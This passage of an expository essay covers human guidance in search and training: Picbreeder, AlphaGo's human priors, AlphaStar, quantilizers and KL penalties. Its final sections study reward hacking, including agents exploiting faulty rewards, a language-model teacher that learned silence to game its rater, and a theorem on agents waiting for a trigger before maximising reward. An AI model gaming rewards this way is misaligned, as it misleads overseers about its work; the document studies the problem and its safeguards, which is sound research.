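Here $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are the $k$ candidates that behave most like candidate $x$. In mazes where heading straight for the exit leads into a dead end, novelty search found solutions more often, faster and with simpler networks than a search that rewarded closeness to the exit.

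Human taste isn't necessary for keeping the intermediate steps, because novelty search keeps them without anyone judging. But pictures can differ in endless ways, whereas a maze has few distinct places to end up. When Secretan and colleagues let a program choose pictures at random, the networks drew structured patterns that resembled nothing familiar. On Picbreeder, people used their taste to decide which differences were worth pursuing.

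### Two networks behind the same skull

Kumar and colleagues also compared the insides of networks that draw the same picture. For the skull, a butterfly and an apple, they took the Picbreeder network in its layered form and trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights. The two networks produced practically identical pictures.

In the Picbreeder skull network, changing one weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. In the apple network, changing a single weight swings the stem from side to side. Similar changes to the trained networks mostly produced meaningless distortions and broke the symmetry. The Picbreeder skull network uses the same parts to draw both sides from early in the network, while the trained one assembles them from a patchwork and becomes symmetric only at the output.

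Someone who saw only the two finished skulls couldn't detect this difference. Picbreeder's visitors didn't inspect the networks either, but the pictures they picked along the way still led to orderly networks.

The comparison can't show that people's taste caused the order in Picbreeder's networks. Those networks also grew from small beginnings, picked up symmetry before detail and had no fixed target, whereas the trained networks had their full size from the start. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these factors. They looked closely at only three pictures, although they cite earlier work that found similar order in many Picbreeder networks. In the re-evolution experiment, the algorithm also grew networks from small beginnings, but it produced bloated ones when it had a target. This suggests that growing from small networks isn't enough, although a bloated network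 isn't necessarily disordered.

Two newer results suggest that people may not be essential. Earle and colleagues had an AI model choose which pictures to breed. When they changed single weights behind one of the results, a skull, the picture changed smoothly and usually remained a skull, though no weight neatly controlled the mouth or an eye. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) kept gradient descent but added a second network to compress the first network's internal activity. Training then favours activity that is easy to compress, and the resulting networks drew the butterfly with visibly more regular internal patterns.

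Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether orderly internal structure has any practical benefit. They retrained networks on only part of a picture, such as the mouth of the skull, switching between an open mouth and the original for 30 cycles. The Picbreeder network kept the rest of the face intact, while the conventionally trained network's face gradually deteriorated. Most of the changes they tried came from varying the Picbreeder networks' own weights, which gave those networks an advantage, but the Picbreeder networks also did better on two edits made by a separate image model. The orderly structure helped only with changes that suited it. When the new picture had an X painted across one side, both kinds of network lost much of the original.

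### Language models as judges of what is interesting

Picbreeder needed people to make well over a hundred thousand selections. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a language model could do this kind of work, since it has learned from human writing what people find interesting. The proposal was for an agent with an endless supply of tasks to practise. The agent's own progress can show which tasks it can learn, but not which are worth learning. An agent that has stacked three blocks could go on to four, five and six, improving each time without learning much new. The language model steers it towards tasks that people would find interesting.

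In the successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model also invents the tasks and writes the code for them. A second check filters what the agent gets to practise by comparing each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and keeping it only if it is judged interestingly different.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) accepts that OMNI works in practice, but objects that what a person would want to learn next may not help an artificial learner. A filter modelled on human interest could therefore keep an agent out of areas that people haven't explored.

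*QD-Rec* (2026), a more recent system, measured a related problem. It evolves recommendations and uses a language model to decide whether each new one differs enough from its nearest neighbours to enter the archive. The archive kept growing, but the average distance between its entries changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that new entries differed from their neighbours but stayed within the region the archive already covered, which a nearest-neighbour test allows.

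### People who say what counts as different

People can also define what counts as variety, while a score measures quality. Quality-diversity algorithms sort candidates into cells by chosen features, such as a robot's height and speed, and keep the best-scoring candidate in each cell. People normally choose the features by hand. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023), Ding and colleagues learned them from human feedback instead. Their method found more varied solutions than methods that derive the features from data without human help, and it compared well with using expert-designed features. It also substantially increased the variety of pictures from a text-to-image generator.

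*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced a similar method and reported that it produced solutions that were more diverse under human preference. Some advantage on that measure is expected, because the method learns what people count as different.

In these methods, human judgement widens the search in directions that people notice. If two robots look alike to people but work in different ways, they may land in the same cell, and the algorithm discards the one with the lower score. It could therefore discard an unusual mechanism that looks familiar before anyone has improved it. People would find an odd-looking solution more easily because it gets its own cell.

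### Human taste, a model's taste and chance

Earle and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether taste widens a search. They rebuilt Picbreeder and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret images, choose the pictures in 2,000 sessions per run. They compared its archives with the one people made and with one made by random choices. The table shows how well each archive covered 1,824 common objects and how widely its pictures varied in appearance and in meaning. Higher numbers are better, though the units have no everyday interpretation.

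| Who chose | Common objects | Spread of appearance | Spread of meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini, with a quarter of actions random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Gemini, with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

People's choices made the pictures more recognisable and more varied than random choices did. Gemini's choices also made them more recognisable, but hardly more varied. People tended to favour familiar subjects, and "Face", "Eye" and "Alien" were among the most common labels, but the ten most common labels covered only 14% of the pictures.

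Gemini kept returning to the same forms and published dozens of near-copies of them. Its picture of a car descended from pictures of a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, among others, while people had reached a similar car by way of a face, an eye and a frog. Some of this narrowness may come from the instructions, which told the model to aim for familiar objects. A newer model might do better, although Gemini 3 Pro did worse than 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms.

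People probably produced more variety partly because they disagreed, and Picbreeder let each of them breed whichever pictures they liked. Suppose 500 people see an odd picture and each has a 1% chance of continuing it. The chance that at least one does is over 99%, but the picture would almost certainly lose a majority vote. An earlier project, Living Image, pooled its visitors' votes. Secretan and colleagues report that it collected 8,346 votes in 14 months but completed only 25 generations, and that conflicting choices made it hard to reach anything recognisable.

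Earle and colleagues tried to imitate this disagreement by giving Gemini different personalities. With ten personalities, each tended to stay in its own part of the archive, and one looking for the red of terracotta clay filled its part with almost identical swatches. With 1,000, a personality could rarely find its own earlier pictures to build on, so it usually had to start from those of others. The pictures then varied slightly more in meaning than those in the human archive, but between 10 and 20% of them were dense, unreadable patterns that were almost absent from the other runs. Earle and colleagues suspect that these patterns satisfied many personalities at once without depicting anything. If so, part of the measured variety came from pictures that depict nothing.

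## Learning from human games: Go and StarCraft

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules settle who has won, whereas nobody can prove that one picture is better than another. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, used records of human games to decide which moves to examine, then judged those moves by how likely they were to win. Because Go has a definite winner, researchers can measure how much human habits help and harm a search.

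### How human moves guided the search

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a neural network to predict strong human players' moves, using about 28 million positions from an online Go server. In positions it had not seen, its top prediction matched the human's move 57% of the time.

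To choose a move, AlphaGo runs many simulations, which are imagined continuations of the game. At each position $s$ in a simulation, it follows the move $a$ with the highest total of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average result of the simulations of the move so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The second term is an exploration bonus, where $P$ is the move's prior, the network's estimate of how likely a human would be to play it, and $N$ is the number of times AlphaGo has simulated each move. The constant $c$ was 5 when AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. After the simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it simulated most often.

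The bonus shrinks each time the simulations try the move, so after enough simulations the results outweigh the prior. The prior is therefore a soft filter that affects how soon and how often AlphaGo examines a move, but a move's popularity with people does not itself add to its $Q$.

Compare a move with a prior of 0.1 and one with a prior of 0.0001. If the simulations have tried both equally often, the second gets a bonus 1,000 times smaller. If both keep producing equally good results, the search ends up trying the first about 1,000 times as often. The wait for a first try can be even more lopsided, because the bonus of an untried move after $n$ simulations is $5P\sqrt{n}$:

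| Simulations so far | Bonus at prior 0.1 | Bonus at prior 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.5 |

Two values of $Q$ can differ by at most 2, so the search tries the first move almost at once. The second move needs a million times as many simulations to reach the same bonus. If it needs a bonus of 0.1 to be chosen over the other moves, the search won't try it until 40,000 simulations have run.

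These figures use the priors as they enter the formula, after AlphaGo has adjusted the network's probabilities with a setting of 0.67. The paper calls this setting a temperature but writes it like an exponent. A thousandfold gap between two probabilities would shrink to about a hundredfold if the setting is an exponent, but grow to about 30,000-fold if it is a temperature in the usual sense.

Silver and colleagues also trained a copy of the network further by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, but it was a worse guide for the search. They explain that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-trained network concentrates on the single best one. However, a network that predicted the winner from a given position did better when it was trained on the stronger copy's games. AlphaGo therefore worked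 best when it used human games to choose which moves to examine and self-play to help judge them. Torne and colleagues later separated guidance from reward in a similar way for robots.

### Moves 37 and 78

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and won four. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. After the match, Google put the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same figure for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only game he won.

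Both estimates come from the company that built AlphaGo. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page repeats them, but neither it nor the original statement explains the calculation. The figures probably came from the network that predicts human moves. That network learned largely from strong amateurs, so it may have underestimated the chance that a top professional would play such a move. An estimate this small is also hard to check, because one would have to see whether moves given this probability occur about once in 10,000 times. It is safest to read the numbers as "very unlikely".

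Move 37's prior of 0.0001 was a fairly small obstacle. AlphaGo was choosing its next move, so every simulation started from the current position. Silver and colleagues report about 1,000 simulated games per second for each processor thread, so 40 threads would run about 40,000 in a second. Once AlphaGo had tried the move in simulations, good results could make up for its low prior.

With Move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones, and AlphaGo then played badly. A common explanation is that AlphaGo's search had neglected the move because the network gave it a very low probability of being played by a human. The formula makes this plausible. To prepare for an opponent's move, AlphaGo has to examine it several moves in advance, when only some simulations reach it. If 1% of them reach the position before Lee's move, 40,000 simulations there require four million in total. But Google's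 statement doesn't include how often the search tried the move.

The team looked for a fault the next day and found none, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). Ioannis Antonoglou, a team member, told the outlet that the only bug was Lee's ingenuity. This fits the common explanation that the search neglected an unlikely move, since it was designed to neglect such moves.

If DeepMind had used the same network as a hard filter and removed every move with a prior below 1 in 1,000, AlphaGo could not have played Move 37, no matter how many simulations it ran. It also could not have foreseen Move 78, which the real AlphaGo might have found with more time. Lee could still have played Move 78, because the filter would have limited only AlphaGo's search. Some earlier Go programs used a similar filter, searching only the moves that a human was likely to play.

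Even if such a cut-off removed only 1% of the moves people choose, a player would make at least one forbidden move in more than half of their games. A player makes about 75 moves in a game, and $0.99^{75}$ is about 0.47. The cut-off would still look harmless if one checked only how well it matched human play, because it would allow 99% of the moves people choose.

How much the cut-off would weaken AlphaGo is unknown. AlphaGo might have won the second game without Move 37, and the cut-off would mostly exclude bad moves. On a board with about 250 legal moves, many must have very low priors, most of them because they are poor.

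### Telling a strange move from a mistake

Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that almost all the commentators agreed no human would play Move 37. Quartz's *It's not a human move* reported that some observers thought it must be a glitch. Fan Hui, who had been advising the AlphaGo team since his own defeat, was also puzzled, but he began to see the point of the move after about ten seconds. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. He later said he had thought AlphaGo was merely a calculating machine until this move changed his mind, and he called the move creative.

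Experts immediately noticed that the move was strange, but at first many couldn't tell whether it was good. If AlphaGo had needed approval before playing, as in the step-by-step method of Farquhar and colleagues, Fan Hui's answer might have depended on whether he had five seconds or a minute to consider the move. Knowing that AlphaGo had won the game may also have influenced some of the later praise.

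AlphaGo's builders faced the same problem when the program collapsed in the fourth game. Even with full access to the system, they couldn't immediately tell whether it had malfunctioned or been outplayed. David Silver, the lead researcher, cancelled the next day's sightseeing so that the team could find out.

Experts sometimes recognise a better move when they look again. After an informal game in 2015, Fan Hui preferred the reply AlphaGo had predicted to the one he had played. But a few famous moves can't show how reliable such judgements are. In a proper test, experts would sort strong unusual moves from unusual blunders without knowing who played them or how the games ended.

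Mathematicians had a comparable surprise in autumn 2026, though here a proof settled the question. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about $n^{2.25}$ operations. Many researchers had expected 2, as Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A month earlier the company had published an AI-generated algorithm that multiplies two n-digit integers in very slightly fewer than $n \log n$ steps, which Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Experts had widely believed that nothing could beat $n \log n$. Both expectations were wrong, so a filter that removed the approaches experts thought hopeless might have blocked either result. The models found these results despite having learned from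 human text. But nobody ran the same searches with such a filter, so the proofs can't show how much it would have hindered them.

### AlphaGo Zero learns without human games

In 2017 DeepMind removed the human games from training altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and played millions of games against itself. It still used priors to guide its search, but they came from its own earlier searches. After each batch of games, training adjusted its network to reduce

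$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. Here $v$ is the network's prediction of the result and $z$ is the actual result. For each move $a$, $p_a$ is the network's prior and $\pi_a$ reflects how often the search tried the move. If the search kept returning to a move that the network had rated poorly, training raised that move's prior for future games.

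A program that learns from its own preferences can get stuck in them, so DeepMind added random noise to the priors for the program's next move. The network's estimate supplied 75% of each prior and the noise supplied 25%. With 250 legal moves, the noise adds 0.001 to each prior on average, which would raise a prior of 0.0001 about tenfold. The noise is very uneven and changes with each search, so it gives a few random moves a large boost each time.

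For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind also dropped a hard filter that all earlier programs, including AlphaGo, had used. The filter barred a program from filling in its own "eyes", the empty points that keep a group of stones alive. Filling them is nearly always a terrible move, but AlphaGo Zero was allowed to try it and learn that for itself.

Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

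| Program | Human games in training | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. That score is weak evidence about the value of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a much better network. Two changes to the network's design each added roughly 600 Elo points.

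AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison for AlphaGo Zero because it used the same network design, learning algorithm and basic search, but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of their 100 games. AlphaGo Master also used some handcrafted features and quick simulated games that AlphaGo Zero didn't use, so starting from human games may not explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison gives no sign that human games improved the final result.

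The main benefit of human games was a head start. Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design only to predict human moves. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours.

*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) says the program is powerful because it is no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge. It did train without that constraint, but human knowledge had not completely confined the earlier AlphaGo either, since that version found Move 37 with priors from human games.

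### What AlphaGo Zero kept and dropped

AlphaGo Zero independently arrived at many of the moves that people prefer. In professional games, its top-rated move matched the human's 49.0% of the time after three days of training. The larger version that trained for 40 days matched 51.3% of the time, and the network that had learned only to imitate people matched 54.3%.

It also predicted the winners of those games more accurately, with an average squared error of 0.177 or 0.180, compared with 0.207 for the imitator. Predicting what people usually play is evidently a different skill from judging which positions are good.

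AlphaGo Zero's corner openings also matched human play only in part. It rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that Go players use. After ten hours of training, it often played a weak corner move that it later abandoned. After 47 hours, it most often played an invasion at the 3-3 point, the intersection three lines in from both edges, which is also common among professionals. Later it played a new variation more often. A filter built from human joseki would have stopped it from exploring the weak move, but might also have stopped it from finding the new variation.

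AlphaGo Zero also learned in an unusual order. Ladders, long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things a human beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. A teacher who expected it to progress as people do might have concluded that it was failing.

Professionals meanwhile began trying AlphaGo's openings in tournaments, including ones that experts might have thought ill-conceived two years earlier, according to Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017). These experiments hadn't yet led to consistent victories, perhaps because the players didn't know how best to follow up. They had come to accept the strange moves because a stronger player made them, even though no one fully understood why some of them worked. If overseers likewise accept an agent's strange actions because of its record of success, they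 can end up approving bad ones too.

### StarCraft, where human games were essential

Two years later, DeepMind got the opposite result in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's bases. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained their program, AlphaStar, to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then had it play against versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The final version was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked players.

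AlphaStar kept using the human games after the imitation stage. It received a penalty whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation policy. In some games it also received an extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the first 20 buildings and units the player made. Vinyals and colleagues used both measures to keep AlphaStar exploring a variety of human strategies, but the measures also work partly by scoring how it plays.

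Vinyals and colleagues trained simpler versions of the agent on a single map to see how much each measure mattered. The ratings again use the Elo scale, with a bot that never acts rated zero.

| Use of human data | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
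| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

The agent that learned without human data would be expected to beat the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, rated 418, about 18% of the time.

When the StarCraft agent only started from human play, reinforcement learning added just 84 points to imitation. A penalty for departing from human play added another 380, so the agent benefited from staying close to it throughout training. Knox and Stone, by contrast, had wanted human influence to fade.

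These agents trained for at most ten billion steps. An agent without human data might do better with more training or a better way of exploring, so the experiment doesn't show that StarCraft is impossible to learn from scratch.

### Why the two games differ

Good strategies are much harder to find by accident in StarCraft than in Go. A Go player chooses one of at most 361 points or passes, while AlphaStar has about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step and takes thousands of actions in a game. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so training discourages it from building them. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to both build them and use them well, which takes a precise series of actions over thousands of steps.

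If a strategy requires 20 correct choices in a row, and an agent has a one in ten chance of making each one, it will complete the sequence on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts. An agent that imitates people may be able to carry out the whole sequence from the start.

Go also allows a program to look ahead. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules and could see the entire board, so it could simulate the consequences of a move before playing it. Its search usually found stronger moves than its network would have chosen alone, and the network was then trained on those moves. AlphaStar couldn't see everything its opponent was doing, and it chose its actions without such a search. It had to learn from games it had played, so it couldn't learn to use aircraft well unless one of those games included a good use of them.

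StarCraft strategies can also beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that trains only against itself may keep switching between them without improving. To counter this, Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar against a large pool of earlier versions of itself and specialised opponents. The human strategies also helped keep its play varied.

### Human limits that changed how AlphaStar won

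Vinyals and colleagues also limited how fast AlphaStar could act, because a program that gives thousands of commands a minute can win through speed alone. They consulted professional players about the limits. Surprisingly, doubling the permitted rate lowered the agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,411, and removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. They tentatively suggest that faster agents focus more on perfecting small fights and less on learning varied strategies. A hard limit that people imposed for fairness thus seems to have improved exploration as well.

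As a similar side effect, the human games apparently discouraged a way of winning that AlphaStar's designers hadn't wanted, so no one had to write a rule against it. AlphaStar's controls let it select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, but it doesn't seem to have exploited this advantage. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to its training on human play.

Good strategies may have disappeared in the same way, because the penalty applied to every departure from human play, good or bad. The agent trained without human data played too badly to show whether AlphaStar missed a strong, unfamiliar strategy comparable to AlphaGo's Move 37.

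## Keeping an agent close to human-like behaviour

AlphaStar became much stronger when its training penalised departures from human play. Developers of language models often use the same kind of penalty, but mostly to prevent reward hacking. They start with a base policy, the human-like behaviour a model has learned from human writing, and penalise the model for moving far from it during further training. A related proposal, the quantilizer, limits how much more likely any action can become than it was under the base policy. Both methods are mathematically simple enough that we can work out how much safety they offer and which good strategies they give up.

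### Choosing from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers as an alternative to agents that always take the best action. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of what the base policy would do, measured by probability rather than by number of actions, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. If the base policy takes the top-ranked action 4% of the time and the next one 6% of the time, a quantilizer with a $q$ of 0.1 takes the first 40% of the time and the second 60% of the time.

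Let $D(a)$ be the base policy's probability of taking action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's. The quantilizer drops everything outside the top fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by $q$, so that they add up to one. No action can therefore gain more than a factor of $1/q$:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the harm an action does, which is zero or positive. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

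$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the base policy's. For example, suppose $q$ is 0.001 and one in a million typical human decisions is disastrous. From a million such decisions, the quantilizer keeps the thousand with the highest reward and draws one at random. In the worst case, the disaster is among that thousand, and the chance of drawing it is one in a thousand. The designers don't need to know which action is disastrous for this bound to hold.

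A larger $q$ is safer but earns less. Suppose that rewards under the base policy follow a bell curve:

| $q$ | Average reward, in standard deviations above the base policy's | Highest possible chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | No limit |

Raising $q$ from 0.001 to 0.1 makes the limit on disasters 100 times stricter and gives up almost half of the gain in reward. It also makes rare good actions rarer, because the same limit applies to every action. If people would play AlphaGo's Move 37 once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with a $q$ of 0.1 would play it at most once in 1,000.

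### When the bound is worth having

Among all policies that give each action at most $1/q$ times its base probability, the quantilizer earns the most reward, since it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap permits. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) showed that quantilizers have the best guarantee when the reward may overrate an action by any amount but can underrate it only by a limited amount. If the reward can also underrate actions without limit, only imitation guarantees anything. This is because people's ordinary actions may have harms and offsetting benefits that the reward doesn't count, and a quantilizer can multiply the harms while dropping the benefits.

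Repeated decisions weaken the bound too. With a $q$ of 0.1, each choice can become ten times as likely, so a series of six choices can become a million times as likely. If a disaster requires six specific moves in a row, and the base policy would make them only one time in a million, the quantilizer might make them every time. Applying $q$ to whole plans avoids this, but the agent then has to compare many complete plans to find the best fraction.

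*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trusted base policy would come from, and warns that lowering $q$ appears to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. An experimenter who saw only the reward column of the table above would have no reason to stop lowering $q$. According to *when to use quantilization*, the method suits tasks where doing somewhat better than people is enough, and where the reward and human demonstrations together cover everything important.

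Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. Each quantilizer imitated only the highest-scoring fraction of recorded human games. Agents that maximised the reward exploited it in all three tasks. For example, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring. The quantilizers avoided the worst of these exploits and did better than the maximisers on the intended goals.

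Quantilizers did not reliably beat plain imitation, though. A quantilizer with a $q$ of 0.01 was much better than an imitator at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse at pinball and at driving a car out of a valley. Of the three tasks, the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. A shortage of examples may partly explain the weaker results, since the best 1% of 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games.

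### The penalty used for language models

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, they commonly subtract a penalty for distance from the base policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability that the base policy gives response $x$ and $\pi(x)$ is the new policy's, then

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

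The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours responses that the base policy would rarely give. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward and β sets the weight of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for $r(x)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

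$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so $J$ is highest when π equals $\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that $\pi^*$ has the form of an updated belief, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

The penalty for departing from human-like behaviour is formally a score, but it acts as a soft filter because the optimal policy is the base policy with its probabilities reweighted. Its influence doesn't fade as results come in, unlike that of the human priors in AlphaGo's search.

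The formula shows how much reward an unusual response needs. If the base policy gives one response with a probability near one and another with a probability of one in a million, they draw level when

$$10^{-6} \times e^{\Delta r/\beta} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta r = \beta\log 10^6 \approx 13.8\,\beta$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the rare response's advantage in reward. Around that point the balance shifts quickly:

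| Reward advantage of the rare response | How often the best policy gives it |
| --- | --- |
| 5β | 0.015% |
| 10β | 2.2% |
| 13.8β | 50% |
| 20β | 99.8% |

The main weakness of the penalty compared with a quantilizer is that a large enough reward can outweigh it. If the rare response is a cheat that gets 20β more reward than an honest answer, the best policy under the penalty cheats almost every time. A quantilizer with a $q$ of 0.001 would cheat at most once in a thousand times, no matter how much reward the cheat got. The penalty's advantage is that it lets an excellent rare response become common, which the quantilizer's cap prevents.

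A response with a base probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because any product containing zero is zero. This rarely applies literally, since language models normally give every possible response some probability. But a very unlikely response may still never appear in a limited number of training attempts.

### Close to the imitator, far from the people

The penalty keeps an agent close to the base policy, but its designers want the agent to stay close to the people the base policy imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can be close to the base policy and very far from those people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the base policy, having learned from limited data, gives it a probability of 0.5%. An agent that behaves exactly like the base policy has zero divergence from it but infinite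 divergence from the people.

The theorem concerns how an ideal imitator behaves in new situations, where it has the least relevant data. This imitator considers every hypothesis about human behaviour that a computer program can express, and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each hypothesis, a second one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, then predicts that people will maximise the agent's reward. If the second program is $n$ bits longer, the imitator gives it at least $2^{-n}$ times the weight of the first. Data from before the event can't change this ratio, because both programs make the same predictions about that data.

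An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximise its reward from then on, at a total divergence of at most about $0.69n$. If $n$ were 20, this would be 13.9, roughly what a single one-in-a-million response adds. Real programs would need more bits, but the divergence doesn't rise with how long the agent maximises. More training data helps very little. It removes some of the simple events that could serve as the trigger, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the simplest remaining one becomes more complex extraordinarily slowly.

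Such an imitator would need unlimited computing power, so no real system is one. The argument also assumes that near-maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of it on a real language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral served as both the student and the base policy. A fixed penalty for diverging from the base policy didn't work well, because once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning. So they gave the agent a fixed budget of 10 or 20 units of divergence for the whole conversation.

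The agent learned to say nothing, after which the student said nothing either, and the program that rated the replies scored silence as neutral, which was worth half the maximum reward. A divergence budget of 10 lets the agent always do what the base policy would do in about one conversation in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would respond with silence. A language model that compared transcripts preferred the original model's teaching to that of the agents with a budget of 20 in 89% of cases. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, even though the average divergence per token (a word or piece of a word) was lower.

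The experiment used only six fully trained agents and one task, and the outcome was poor teaching rather than a disaster. It also suggests that an overseer might look for a sudden rise in divergence, which occurred when the agent used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. Continuing the pattern then added little divergence, so someone who checked divergence only in later parts of the conversation would have found almost nothing unusual.

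### Two ways to strengthen the constraint

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator so that it keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them does. If three models put an action at 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator uses 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the true model of the person is in the set, staying close to this imitator guarantees staying at least as close to the person.

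Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently for a large model. The imitator also blocks a good action whenever even one plausible model assigns it zero probability. Cohen and colleagues accept that keeping an agent away from radically inhuman behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people.

A few months before that objection appeared, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) had proposed changing the measure of distance. It calls a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy visits. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow as long as every car drives as a human would. Reward hacking occurs when an agent maximises a reasonable proxy and ends up with less true reward than the base policy.

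Laidlaw and colleagues compare how much of its time each policy spends in each situation taking each action. Writing these shares as $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$, they use the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1$$

The chi-squared divergence has no logarithm, so it penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy far more heavily than the KL divergence does. If an agent spends 1% of its time on something that the base policy does a millionth of the time, and otherwise behaves the same, the KL divergence is about 0.08 and the chi-squared divergence is about 100. Measuring how much time the agent spends in each situation also detects small changes in action that lead to very different situations.

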